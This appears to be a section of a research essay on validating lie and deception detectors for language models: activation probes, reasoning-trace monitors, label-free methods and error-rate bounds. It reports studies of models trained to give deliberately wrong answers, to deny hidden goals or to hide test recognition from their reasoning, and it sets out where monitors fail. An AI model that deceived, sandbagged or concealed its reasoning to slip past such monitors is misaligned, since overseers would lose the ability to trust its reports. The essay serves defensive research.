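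Training a second probe on labels of a different origin can expose this. Donnelly and colleagues' other four probes took their labels from the wording of contrasting prompts. On WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, the best trace-trained probe predicted the section sign that their organism uses to mark a suspected test with an AUROC of 0.794. A probe built from contrasting prompts scored 0.477 on the same conversations, which is about chance. Two probes meant to detect test recognition can therefore behave quite differently when their labels come from different sources.

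The signals also overlap because a model's activations can depend on text it has already written. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this overlap. A trace monitor receives the prompt and the written reasoning, while an activation monitor also receives the model's unwritten computation. The best possible activation monitor therefore has an advantage only if the unwritten computation contains relevant information that the trace does not. If it contains none, the activation monitor's agreement with the trace monitor adds no evidence.

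In the worked example, a probe that only repeated the trace reader's verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 1 once that verdict was known. The three flags would then provide only as much evidence as two, and the probability of a lie would be 39% instead of 84%.

Panfilov and colleagues provide evidence that a real probe can depend on the trace in this way. Their probe averaged its scores over both the reasoning and the answer. They fine-tuned two models to give deliberately wrong answers to maths problems about harmful subjects without being prompted to. The probe worked well on the first model, whose reasoning stated its plan to deceive. They report that it gave no meaningful signal on the second, whose answers did not match its reasoning. The probe may have been responding to the written plan. Alternatively, the second model may have learned to make errors without representing them as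 deception, in which case there may have been nothing for the probe to detect.

To test whether a probe relies on text in the reasoning trace, researchers can remove the trace and run the model again on the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for their main results on models that followed a misleading answer key. In a separate experiment with two model families, keeping the trace raised every probe's AUROC. Some of those traces mentioned the answer key, so the improvement may have come from text that a trace reader could also have used. Researchers can leave the trace in accidentally, because standard formatting removes earlier reasoning for some models but keeps it for others, such as Kimi K3.

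A low score after the trace is removed doesn't prove that the probe was responding to the text, because a model may hold a belief only while its reasoning is in the context. A less disruptive test is to take the trace of an honest episode and add a sentence about someone else's plan to deny something. If the probe's score jumps, the probe probably responds to mentions of deception.

Researchers can also measure what a probe adds beyond the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the *black-to-white boost*, which is how much a monitor that reads the text improves when it also receives the probe's scores. If the probe only detects what the monitor can already read, the boost should be small or zero, even if the probe is accurate by itself.

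### Cues, definitions and filters

Signals can respond to the same feature of a scenario even when none is derived from another. Donnelly and colleagues found a clear case in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Their prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The table shows how well four methods predicted the sign from the model's activations just before it began to reason.

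| Method | BBH | WildChat | EvalAwareBench | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from contrasting prompts | 0.931 | 0.477 | 0.494 | 0.443 |
| Probe from trace labels | 0.850 | 0.794 | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.777 | 0.821 | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Activation oracle | 0.716 | 0.562 | 0.702 | 0.517 |

Four methods built in different ways all agree with the model's behaviour on BBH, but each could have picked up the opening word, or the kind of task that went with it, without detecting whether the model thought it was being tested. At the start of the reasoning, the AUROC of the probe built from contrasting prompts had already fallen from 0.931 to 0.427, while the other probe's had risen to 0.929.

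On WildChat, the probe trained on trace labels and the Jacobian lens, which looks for words associated with evaluation, both predicted the sign fairly well. This agreement is more interesting because the lens wasn't trained on the trace judge's labels, so shared mistakes from that judge can't explain it. The two may still share an unidentified cue, and neither did well on Triggers.

To test for a shared cue, researchers need honest controls that contain it. In BBH, they would compare only prompts that begin with the same word. For role-play, they would include characters who tell the truth and actors who recite someone else's lie.

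Panfilov and colleagues' results show why the choice of control can matter. Their probes flagged over 99% of the deliberately flawed answers to harmful requests and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests. The ordinary requests were about harmless subjects, so a probe that detected a dangerous subject or an instruction to deceive could have produced the same result. A set of maths problems called EvilMath provided better controls because every problem had a harmful subject and came with an instruction to deceive, but the model sometimes ignored the instruction and answered correctly.

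The probe's false-flag rate rose from 0.5% on ordinary requests to about 10% on these correct answers for Qwen3-32B, and from 2.5% to about 8% for QwQ-32B. (The higher figures come from the paper's counts, because its false-positive-rate column appears to show the share of flags that were wrong.) A different threshold could explain part of the rise, but the controls with the harmful subject and the instruction were clearly harder.

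A shared definition can also create agreement. If researchers use one definition of lying to build a dataset, instruct a judge and evaluate a probe, all three may treat a borderline case the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, gave the model that checked the FIBS labels a definition similar to their own. Their estimated error rate therefore measures how consistently the labels follow the definition. It would miss cases where the definition was wrong for someone's purpose, such as, perhaps, a medieval peasant's false beliefs or a statement that was true but misleading.

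To find these cases, researchers could relabel a sample under a rival definition, such as one that requires an intention to mislead. If the signals stop agreeing, part of their agreement came from the definition. Changing the judge also helps, because two judges can label the same responses differently under the same instructions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the share of a model's responses labeled misaligned rose from 3.7% to 8.0%, even though the responses were the same.

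Finally, researchers may keep only the episodes on which their signals agree, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with the judge and trace monitor that labelled their model organisms' denials. This works well for removing errors that affect one signal at a time, but it keeps errors the signals share. In the role-play example, role-plays make up half of any one signal's false flags, but 95% of those that remain if researchers keep an episode as a lie only when two signals flag it. The two signals agree on every remaining case because the researchers selected for agreement, so that agreement can't count as evidence that the labels are right.

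Researchers who keep only the episodes on which two signals agree can check the effect of this filter by saving the rejected episodes, labelling a sample of them by some other means, and running the probe on that sample. A probe that does well only on the retained episodes may be detecting whatever made the two signals agree. Researchers should also re-examine some of the retained episodes, because these include the cases where both signals made the same error.

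### Comparisons on the same episodes

The best test of conditional independence would apply all three kinds of evidence to the same episodes and count how often their errors matched. Panfilov and colleagues come fairly close with EvilMath. They first identified the problems each model could solve when the subject was harmless, then labeled a wrong answer to the harmful version dishonest and a correct one honest. The labels therefore came from the transcript and the known solution. They also applied a language model monitor to the reasoning trace and a probe to the activations.

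For QwQ-32B, the probe and a GPT-5 monitor given only the trace classified every episode the same way. This agreement is weaker support for both than it seems, because the probe disagreed with the label on about 8 of 170 episodes, and the monitor must have disagreed with the same labels.

Panfilov and colleagues don't report the overlap for the other models, but we can use their figures to set limits on it. Two detectors disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. On Qwen3-32B, the probe disagreed with the label on 17 of 170 episodes and with the GPT-5 monitor on about 4, so the monitor shared at least 13 of the probe's 17 apparent errors. If their errors had been independent, we would expect about 2 shared errors.

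The probe also reads the reasoning, so the same sentences may have misled both the probe and the monitor. The labels could also be wrong. About 15 of the probe's 17 apparent errors on Qwen3-32B were correct answers that it flagged as deceptive. If the model intended to give a wrong answer and gave the right one by accident, the probe and the monitor were right to flag deception. If it considered deceiving the user and then decided not to, the label was right and both detectors were wrong. Agreement between the probe and the monitor can't separate these explanations, but reading the traces of those episodes might.

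High agreement can also mean very little when lies are rare. Only 4 of Qwen3-8B's 172 answers were deliberately wrong. The GPT-5 monitor caught none of them, yet it agreed with the probe on about 94% of episodes because both classified most episodes as honest.

Panfilov and colleagues also argue from convergence, supporting the probe with four checks: the known answers, the trace monitors, an experiment that changed the model's activations, and a model fine-tuned to deceive without instructions. The third check is useful because pushing activations along the probe's direction could reduce dishonest answers on EvilMath to 5% or raise them to 96%. But all four checks rely at least partly on EvilMath, which the researchers also used to choose the layer the probe would read. An unusual feature of that dataset could therefore affect every check.

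Donnelly and colleagues also compare behaviour, traces and activations on the same prompts, but they study whether a model recognises a test. The behaviour and activations came from their model organism. Most of the useful traces came from the original model, because training had taught the organism to leave this recognition out of its reasoning. Across 3,176 prompts, the organism's section sign was only weakly associated with the original model's written recognition of a test (rank correlation 0.26). Since the sign and the traces came from different models, the comparison can't show how often the three kinds of evidence are wrong about the same episode. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran probes and transcript monitors on the same agent episodes, but their main results score each separately.

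None of these studies reports how often transcript, trace and activation evidence all lead to the same error. Some older evidence suggests that answers and activations can fail on different cases. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked two small language models factual questions and trained probes to judge whether an answer was correct. On science questions, one model's answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of their probabilities 90.5%. Combining them improved on the probe in four of six comparisons, so in those cases the model's answers contained useful information that the probe's did not.

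This result is encouraging, but those questions had known answers and the models had no particular reason to lie. Liu and colleagues found that the model and the probe rarely disagreed when both were confident. Most disagreements occurred when at least one was unsure, so they were poor evidence that the model was saying something it knew to be false.

A study of lying could provide the missing evidence using existing kinds of detectors. Three signals that each either flag or clear an episode can produce eight patterns. Researchers could report how often each pattern occurs among well-established lies, honest statements, and honest controls that contain a suspected cue. Readers could then calculate how strongly three flags together indicate a lie, without assuming that the signals are independent.

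## Methods that need no labels

The study just described would need well-established lies, which are scarce. Two methods are meant to work without them. Contrast-consistent search looks in a model's activations for a pattern with the logical properties that truth should have. Latent class analysis, which medical researchers use when no test for a disease is perfect, estimates the accuracy of several signals from how often they agree. Both can find a pattern without labels, but researchers still need outside evidence to tell what the pattern represents.

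### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for knowledge inside a model without relying on its answers or on human labels. They turn a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One text is true and the other false, but the researchers don't need to know which.

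They run a model on both texts and record the activations. From each "Yes" vector they subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors, and they do the same for "No", so that the last word itself isn't the most obvious difference between the two. A linear probe then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Fitting minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

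consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises the probe unless at least one number is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If both numbers are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25.

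If the model represents truth along a direction in its activations, a probe that reads this direction outputs nearly 1 for the true text in each pair and nearly 0 for the false one, so both losses are close to zero. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to produce such low losses, so they hoped that a probe with a low loss would be reading truth.

The early results were encouraging. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions in its prompt. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. People who want to use activations as ground truth hope for this kind of result, in which the probe stays accurate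 even when the model's answers get worse.

The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, which requires known answers. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end without labels, since "A and B" is false whenever either part is.

### Why other features fit just as well

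Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not special as far as these losses are concerned. Let *h* be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with *h* = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now take a probe with p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its losses are

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

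confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. This probe answers "Yes" to every question about animals, including "Are cats reptiles?", and "No" to everything else. No probe can have a lower loss.

A second theorem covers probes that output numbers between 0 and 1. One can replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions. The pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, so the probe's answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but the consistency loss is still 0.01. The confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula gives a lower loss for numbers near 0 but not for numbers near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the minimum, which keeps the total loss the same. Any probe can therefore be changed to give any set of answers without changing its corrected loss.

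These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that fitting will find them. A linear probe can use a feature in this way only if the activations encode how the feature combines with the answer "Yes" or "No", and they may not do so for most features. The probe that fitting finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which probes it finds in practice.

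In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of probes trained without labels fell to 50% on the reviews. Many of the probes predicted the added word perfectly instead, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

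In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the reviewer's. Probes trained on labels still did well, so the activations contained the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues then described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer to new questions about companies, as Alice would have, although the prompt no longer stated her answer. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that any of these probes read Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, for example, the probe may have detected only whether the answer repeated her word.

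They also compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most and does not require consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, which suggests that the consistency requirement had little effect on what contrast-consistent search found.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a stricter test of consistency would fix the approach, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may be as consistent as its own. If a model had only a few truth-like features, researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, since predicting text from the internet requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. In the Bird Labs model, one obvious candidate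 for such a feature is what the model is supposed to tell customers about its goals. Those answers could be perfectly consistent, and a probe could find them instead of what the model believes.

### What became of the method

Later work has mostly confirmed that the method finds prominent features. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) fitted probes with only one of the two losses. On Amazon reviews, the confidence loss alone gave 94% accuracy, while the consistency loss gave 67%. They found that the confidence loss pushes a probe toward directions in which activations vary a lot. This works well when researchers have built the pairs so carefully that truth is the largest difference between them.

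Schouten and Bloem's own version returns a ranked list of directions instead of one. If the top direction stands out from the rest, the pairs probably differ in a single feature. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, it did not stand out. They read the examples with the most extreme scores and saw that the top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. In one example, a host serves dinner, and the options are that his guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The second direction predicted the correct option 70% of the time, but they needed labels to check that.

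Later work has tried to repair or replace contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, to stop unrelated features from dominating. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, these labels were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63% for contrast-consistent search, even though the researchers used known answers to choose the older method's best layer and direction.

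Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of label-free methods under harder conditions. When they asked whether political claims were factually correct, the verdicts of nearly every method matched the claims' political leaning better than their correctness. They also mixed mathematical answers with opinions about what governments should do, which have no agreed truth value, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A similar probe might give a confident verdict on whether a model believes it has a hidden goal even if there is no fact about exactly what the model believes, as can happen on Dennett's account.

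Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed. Researchers most want label-free methods where they have no labels, so they cannot measure whether the method has worked. Even so, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on contrast-consistent search as a way to extract a model's "latent factual beliefs".

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

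Latent class analysis starts from verdicts instead of activations. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this kind of model to estimate how often individual clinicians were wrong about patients when nobody knew the right answers. If several observers make unrelated mistakes, the pattern of their agreements can reveal how accurate each one is.

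The frequencies of the eight patterns that three signals can produce must add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence of lies (π), a hit rate for each signal (s₁, s₂, s₃) and a false-flag rate for each (f₁, f₂, f₃). If the signals are conditionally independent, each pattern's frequency follows from these. For example, the share of episodes that the first two signals flag and the third clears is

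π · s₁ · s₂ · (1 − s₃) + (1 − π) · f₁ · f₂ · (1 − f₃).

Researchers can usually solve seven equations for seven unknowns without any labels. But doing so uses all the data, and the solution reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the errors were independent. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derive an explicit solution for three tests. They conclude that the estimates have no basis when independence fails, and they caution against using the approach in practice.

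### How a shared error improves every score

As in the earlier example, the three signals each catch 80% of lies and falsely flag 10% of honest episodes. Role-plays are again 5% of the honest episodes and trigger all three signals, but now 20% of 100,000 episodes are lies.

Each signal flags 16,000 of the 20,000 lies and 8,000 of the 80,000 honest episodes, or 24% of all episodes. Any two signals both flag 12,800 lies, 4,000 role-plays and about 211 other honest episodes, or 17.0% of the total. All three flag 10,240 lies, the same 4,000 role-plays and about 11 other honest episodes, or 14.3%.

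A researcher without labels sees only these percentages. Call them *m*, *p₂* and *p₃*. Because the three signals have identical rates here, the seven equations reduce to three, which the researcher can solve by hand. Two quantities measure how much more the signals flag together than unrelated signals would:

C = p₂ − m²

T = p₃ − 3mp₂ + 2m³

Let *d* be the hit rate minus the false-flag rate. If the signals are conditionally independent, then

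C = π(1 − π)d²

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d³.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives T/C = (1 − 2π)d. And since (1 − 2π)² + 4π(1 − π) = 1, it follows that

d = √[(T/C)² + 4C].

The prevalence is then ½[1 − (T/C)/d], the false-flag rate is m − πd, and the hit rate is the false-flag rate plus d. The table shows these steps for the example and for signals whose errors really are independent.

| Step | Independent errors | Shared role-play cue |
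|---|---|---|
| One signal flags (m) | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| A given pair flags (p₂) | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| All three flag (p₃) | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| C | 0.0784 | 0.1125 |
| T | 0.0329 | 0.0477 |
| T/C | 0.420 | 0.424 |
| d | 0.700 | 0.794 |
| Estimated prevalence | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Estimated hit rate | 80.0% | 84.9% |
| Estimated false-flag rate | 10.0% | 5.5% |

With independent errors, the method recovers the true values exactly. With the shared cue, it overestimates the accuracy of every signal. It cannot distinguish role-plays that trigger all three signals from lies that all three catch, so it counts most of those role-plays as lies. This raises the estimated prevalence and hit rates, and the estimates miss about half of the false flags. They imply that an episode flagged by all three signals has a 99.9% chance of being a lie, when the true figure is 72%.

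In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found similar effects in medical testing. They simulated four tests for a disease, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent typically overestimated the hit rates of those two tests, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and sometimes by almost 40. It also underestimated how common the disease was. The model could count patients missed by both tests as healthy, so the other two tests appeared to give more false alarms than they did.

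*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the bias was generally small when the tests' shared cause had a moderate effect. It also notes that a yes-or-no cause with a very strong effect on both tests produces the largest possible dependence. The role-play cue is an extreme cause of this kind. A cue that only made each signal somewhat more likely to flag would cause less bias.

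### Finding a group and naming it

Even when the errors are independent, latent class analysis divides episodes into two groups without identifying which group contains the lies. In the example with the shared cue, one solution has 23.3% lies, a hit rate of 84.9% and a false-flag rate of 5.5%. Another has 76.7% lies, a hit rate of 5.5% and a false-flag rate of 84.9%. Both fit equally well because they describe the same groups with the labels swapped. Okkaoglu and colleagues rule out the swapped version by requiring every test to flag sick people at least as often as healthy ones. This assumption is usually safe, but it doesn't come from the data. Contrast-consistent search has the same ambiguity about which end of its direction means "true".

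Even after researchers settle which group is which, they still don't know whether the flagged group consists of lies. Its members share whatever makes the signals flag together, just as a contrast-consistent probe finds whatever distinguishes the texts most prominently and consistently. In both cases, this could be lying, role-play, agreement with Alice or an unpleasant event.

Naming the pattern may take far less work than labelling a whole dataset. Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment after reading a few extreme examples, and a researcher who read some of the episodes with three flags would soon notice the role-plays. This works because people can recognise sentiment and role-play from text. If the group instead consisted of denials of hidden goals, a researcher could not tell from reading them which were lies.

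### What helps

Adding a fourth signal gives 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test the fit. This test is weak if the new signal shares the same error. If a fourth signal of the same quality also responded to every role-play, the wrong model would still fit closely, and a standard goodness-of-fit test would need about 10,000 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

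A fourth signal that role-plays don't affect is much more useful, but the calculation may make it look like the worst of the four. Suppose it also catches 80% of lies and falsely flags 10% of honest episodes. If researchers keep the estimates for the other three signals and infer the fourth's accuracy from how often it flags the same episodes as they do, its hit rate appears to be only 66%. This is because the signal correctly clears most of the role-plays, but the calculation counts these as missed lies.

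Checks of model fit can also flag the wrong signals. Okkaoglu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in each of 504 settings. Their most sensitive check detected a problem in 74.3% of cases, but it identified the two dependent tests only 12.1% of the time and flagged the two independent ones 64.9% of the time. In one setting where all four tests were 90% accurate, the dependent pair agreed on 87% of patients and every other pair on 82%. Fitting the dependent pair's high agreement shifted the model's other estimates, so it predicted only 79% agreement between the two independent tests. The check worked well mainly when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

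Researchers can also add terms for shared errors to the model, and *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes several ways to do this. With three signals, though, no frequencies are left over to estimate the extra terms. With more signals, different assumptions about the shared errors can fit equally well but give different accuracy estimates. Researchers who know how the signals work can choose between these assumptions, for instance by allowing for shared errors between a probe and the judge that labelled its training data.

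Researchers can also get more equations by comparing populations with different prevalence. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two such populations and each test has the same error rates in both. Each population gives three free frequencies, so there are six in total to estimate six unknowns: two prevalences, two hit rates and two false-flag rates.

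With three signals, the comparison can also reveal a shared error. The table repeats the earlier calculation for populations that differ only in how common lies are. In each population, role-plays make up 5% of honest episodes, and the true rates are 80% for hits and 10% for false flags.

| True prevalence | Estimated prevalence | Estimated hit rate | Estimated false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
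| 5% | 9.4% | 92.1% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 23.3% | 84.9% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 51.9% | 81.5% | 5.6% |

If the independence assumption were correct, the estimated hit rate would be the same in every row. Instead, it falls steadily, which is a sign that something else is triggering the signals. The estimates are least accurate when lies are rare, as they probably are in ordinary use. At a true prevalence of 5%, the calculation gives nearly twice the true number of lies.

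The comparison has its own weakness. If researchers raise the prevalence of lies by putting a model under more pressure, the extra lies may be of a different kind and easier to catch. The estimated hit rate could then change because the true hit rate changed.

A small set of trusted cases is the most direct remedy. If researchers had 60 episodes known to be honest, drawn at random from the same population as the rest, there would be about a 95% chance of finding at least one that all three signals flag. Independent errors at the estimated rate of 5.5% would produce a triple flag in only about one of every 6,000 honest episodes. Even one would therefore be strong evidence of a shared error, and reading the episode might reveal the cause.

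But the trusted cases have to resemble the rest. If researchers trust only simple factual answers, none of the 60 will be a role-play, and the signals will seem fine. Canavan and colleagues encountered a related problem when they combined contrast-consistent search with labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. The combination sometimes did better than either method alone, but not reliably. When the task was to detect malicious computer commands and almost all the training examples were safe, a probe trained only on a few labelled number comparisons did best, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 0.75, even with a large amount of unlabelled data from the command task.

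Researchers can correct the false-flag rates with trusted honest episodes, but to correct the hit rates they also need trusted examples of lying. For hidden goals, those examples have to come from model organisms or from admissions in reasoning traces.

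## Conditions for using one signal as ground truth

Once researchers have some trusted examples of lying, they can use them to decide how far to trust a signal. The answer depends on what they want the signal for. A probe might be good enough to choose which conversations an auditor reads first, but not good enough to overrule a label. It therefore makes sense to treat "ground truth" as a licence that researchers grant a signal for a particular purpose. They should grant it only if five conditions hold:

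1. The labels used to validate the signal recorded the property that the researchers now want to settle.
2. The new cases resemble the ones on which they validated the signal.
3. They have established an upper limit on its error rate, and that limit is low enough for the decision at hand.
4. If they trust the signal because it agrees with others, those signals fail for different reasons.
5. Nobody has since trained the model against the signal.

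### Lies, misleading truths and announced falsehoods

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) argues that a detector could catch every lie and still miss a lot of deception. It uses the example of a US perjury case in which an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal Swiss account.

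Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and a misleading answer that was not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. Berger showed three small models two examples and told them to mislead without saying anything false. Gemma chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 67 times, but Mistral only 22 times.

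Berger then trained truth probes on plain true and false statements and ran them on all the answers. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of the false answers, 47% to 57% of the misleading ones, and 18% to 28% of the honest ones. A lie detector shouldn't flag misleading answers that are true, but a researcher who used these probes as ground truth for deception would label about half of the misleading answers honest.

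Berger changed what the probes flagged by presenting the training statements as answers to questions. The new probes flagged 64% to 82% of the misleading answers and only 5% to 19% of the honest ones. Berger suggests that they may have detected something about deceptiveness. They may instead have detected answers that don't fit the question, such as a statement about predators in response to a question about what a hippopotamus eats. Mistral's new probe flagged misleading answers more often than lies (82% against 65%). The training labels still recorded only whether a statement was true, so researchers can't use them to tell which explanation is right. To use such a probe to settle questions about deception, they would have to validate it on labels for deception.

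Labels for deception can also be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, gives an example of a reply that Liars' Bench counts as deceptive. The model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places the city in Luxembourg. The last claim is false and the model presumably knows it, but the reply as a whole would mislead nobody. A signal validated on such labels might detect deliberate falsehoods well but be poor at detecting attempts to mislead.

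### How far a probe's accuracy carries over

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten deception datasets. The standard probe, of the Goldowsky-Dill type, had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 across the datasets. The researchers also trained probes on instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing a single probe for its performance on a validation set raised the average AUROC by 0.032, while using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

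The larger gain is an upper limit because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probes by their scores on the same datasets. They also created artificial datasets with known kinds of deception. The probe matched to the kind of deception beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect would have even less information for choosing a probe.

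A probe can also do worse than chance on unfamiliar cases. Kumar trained probes on factual questions that models had been told to answer either honestly or falsely, then tested the probes on MASK. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the AUROC was 1.000 on new questions of the original kind but 0.147 on MASK, where the probe usually ranked honest replies above dishonest ones. Reading a different layer didn't solve the problem. Reversing the probe's scores would solve it, but would make the results worse for the 12-billion-parameter version, where the same procedure gave an AUROC of 0.753. A researcher needs labels from MASK to know which probes to reverse.

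Kumar's probes responded to deceptive prompts whether or not the model then lied, and the MASK prompts put pressure on the model in other ways, which may explain the failure. EleutherAI had similar trouble when it tested five of the probes trained for the competition on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

Activations may contain the right information even when a probe fails to use it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on a separate source dataset had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled examples from those tests reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively. Labels from a new setting can therefore improve a probe, but a probe that needs those labels can't be used to produce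 them.

More encouragingly, *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on role-played lies also worked on lies told in a bluffing game, and transferred from one model family to another. However, both kinds of lie were prompted by instructions to deceive, and controls for reply length gave mixed results across model families.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide better evidence that varied training data helps. They trained their probes on FIBS, which draws on 28 kinds of source material, and tested them on agents in SHADE-Arena. The probes were still improving at the full training set size of about 153,000 examples. On the politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

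Even these probes needed some adjustment for each setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using the harmless steps in the test episodes themselves. On BashArena, another collection of agent tasks, they had to ask the model a more specific follow-up question because long episodes produced false positives. Even if the probes ranked lies correctly in a new setting, someone using them would need known harmless cases from that setting to set a threshold.

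### How low an error rate is low enough

How many errors are acceptable depends on whether researchers pursue the weak hope or the strong hope that Cooney and colleagues describe. Under the weak hope, a signal only has to give auditors useful leads. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations contain a lie, and a probe catches half of the lies and flags 5% of the honest conversations. An auditor would have 545 conversations to read, and 50 of them would contain lies, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size. The probe would greatly help the auditor even though it would be a poor source of ground truth.

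Cooney and colleagues give a reason to accept the weak hope. Developers ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, and a model may have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag that model's denial. The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous plans may require a model to be aware of its goal across many conversations. Evidence of what the model believes could then be more informative than a single harmful action, which might be a mistake unlikely to happen again.

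The strong hope requires an upper limit on how often a detector misses lies. Suppose a detector catches all *n* verified lies in a test. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59 (4.85%). So 59 verified lies with no miss are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. If the detector misses one, researchers need 93 lies to make the same claim. To claim a miss rate below 1%, they need 299 lies with no miss.

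These figures assume that each lie is an independent draw from the kind of lie the researchers want to catch. Fifty-nine denials from one model organism don't meet that assumption, because a probe that works on one of them will probably work on most of the others. For a claim about hidden goals in general, it may be better to count organisms than denials. Cooney and colleagues built 13. If a detector worked on all 13, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate across such organisms would still be 21%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the 13 organisms cover only seven hidden behaviours and come from two closely related models.

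Wrong labels create another limit. Suppose 3% of the statements labelled as lies are really honest. A perfect detector would not flag them, so it would appear to miss 3% of the lies. It would pass the test with 59 lies only 17% of the time, which is the chance that all 59 labels are correct. With 400 labelled lies, it would appear to miss about 12, and the researchers could still claim a miss rate below 5%. But the measured rate approaches 3% as the sample grows, so the researchers would need better labels, not just a larger sample, to show that the detector misses fewer than 3% of lies.

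Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong, which would make this floor fairly low for contextual falsehoods. It could be much higher for denials of hidden goals, given the doubts about the maths organism. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own tests, where a perfect lie detector might not score 100%.
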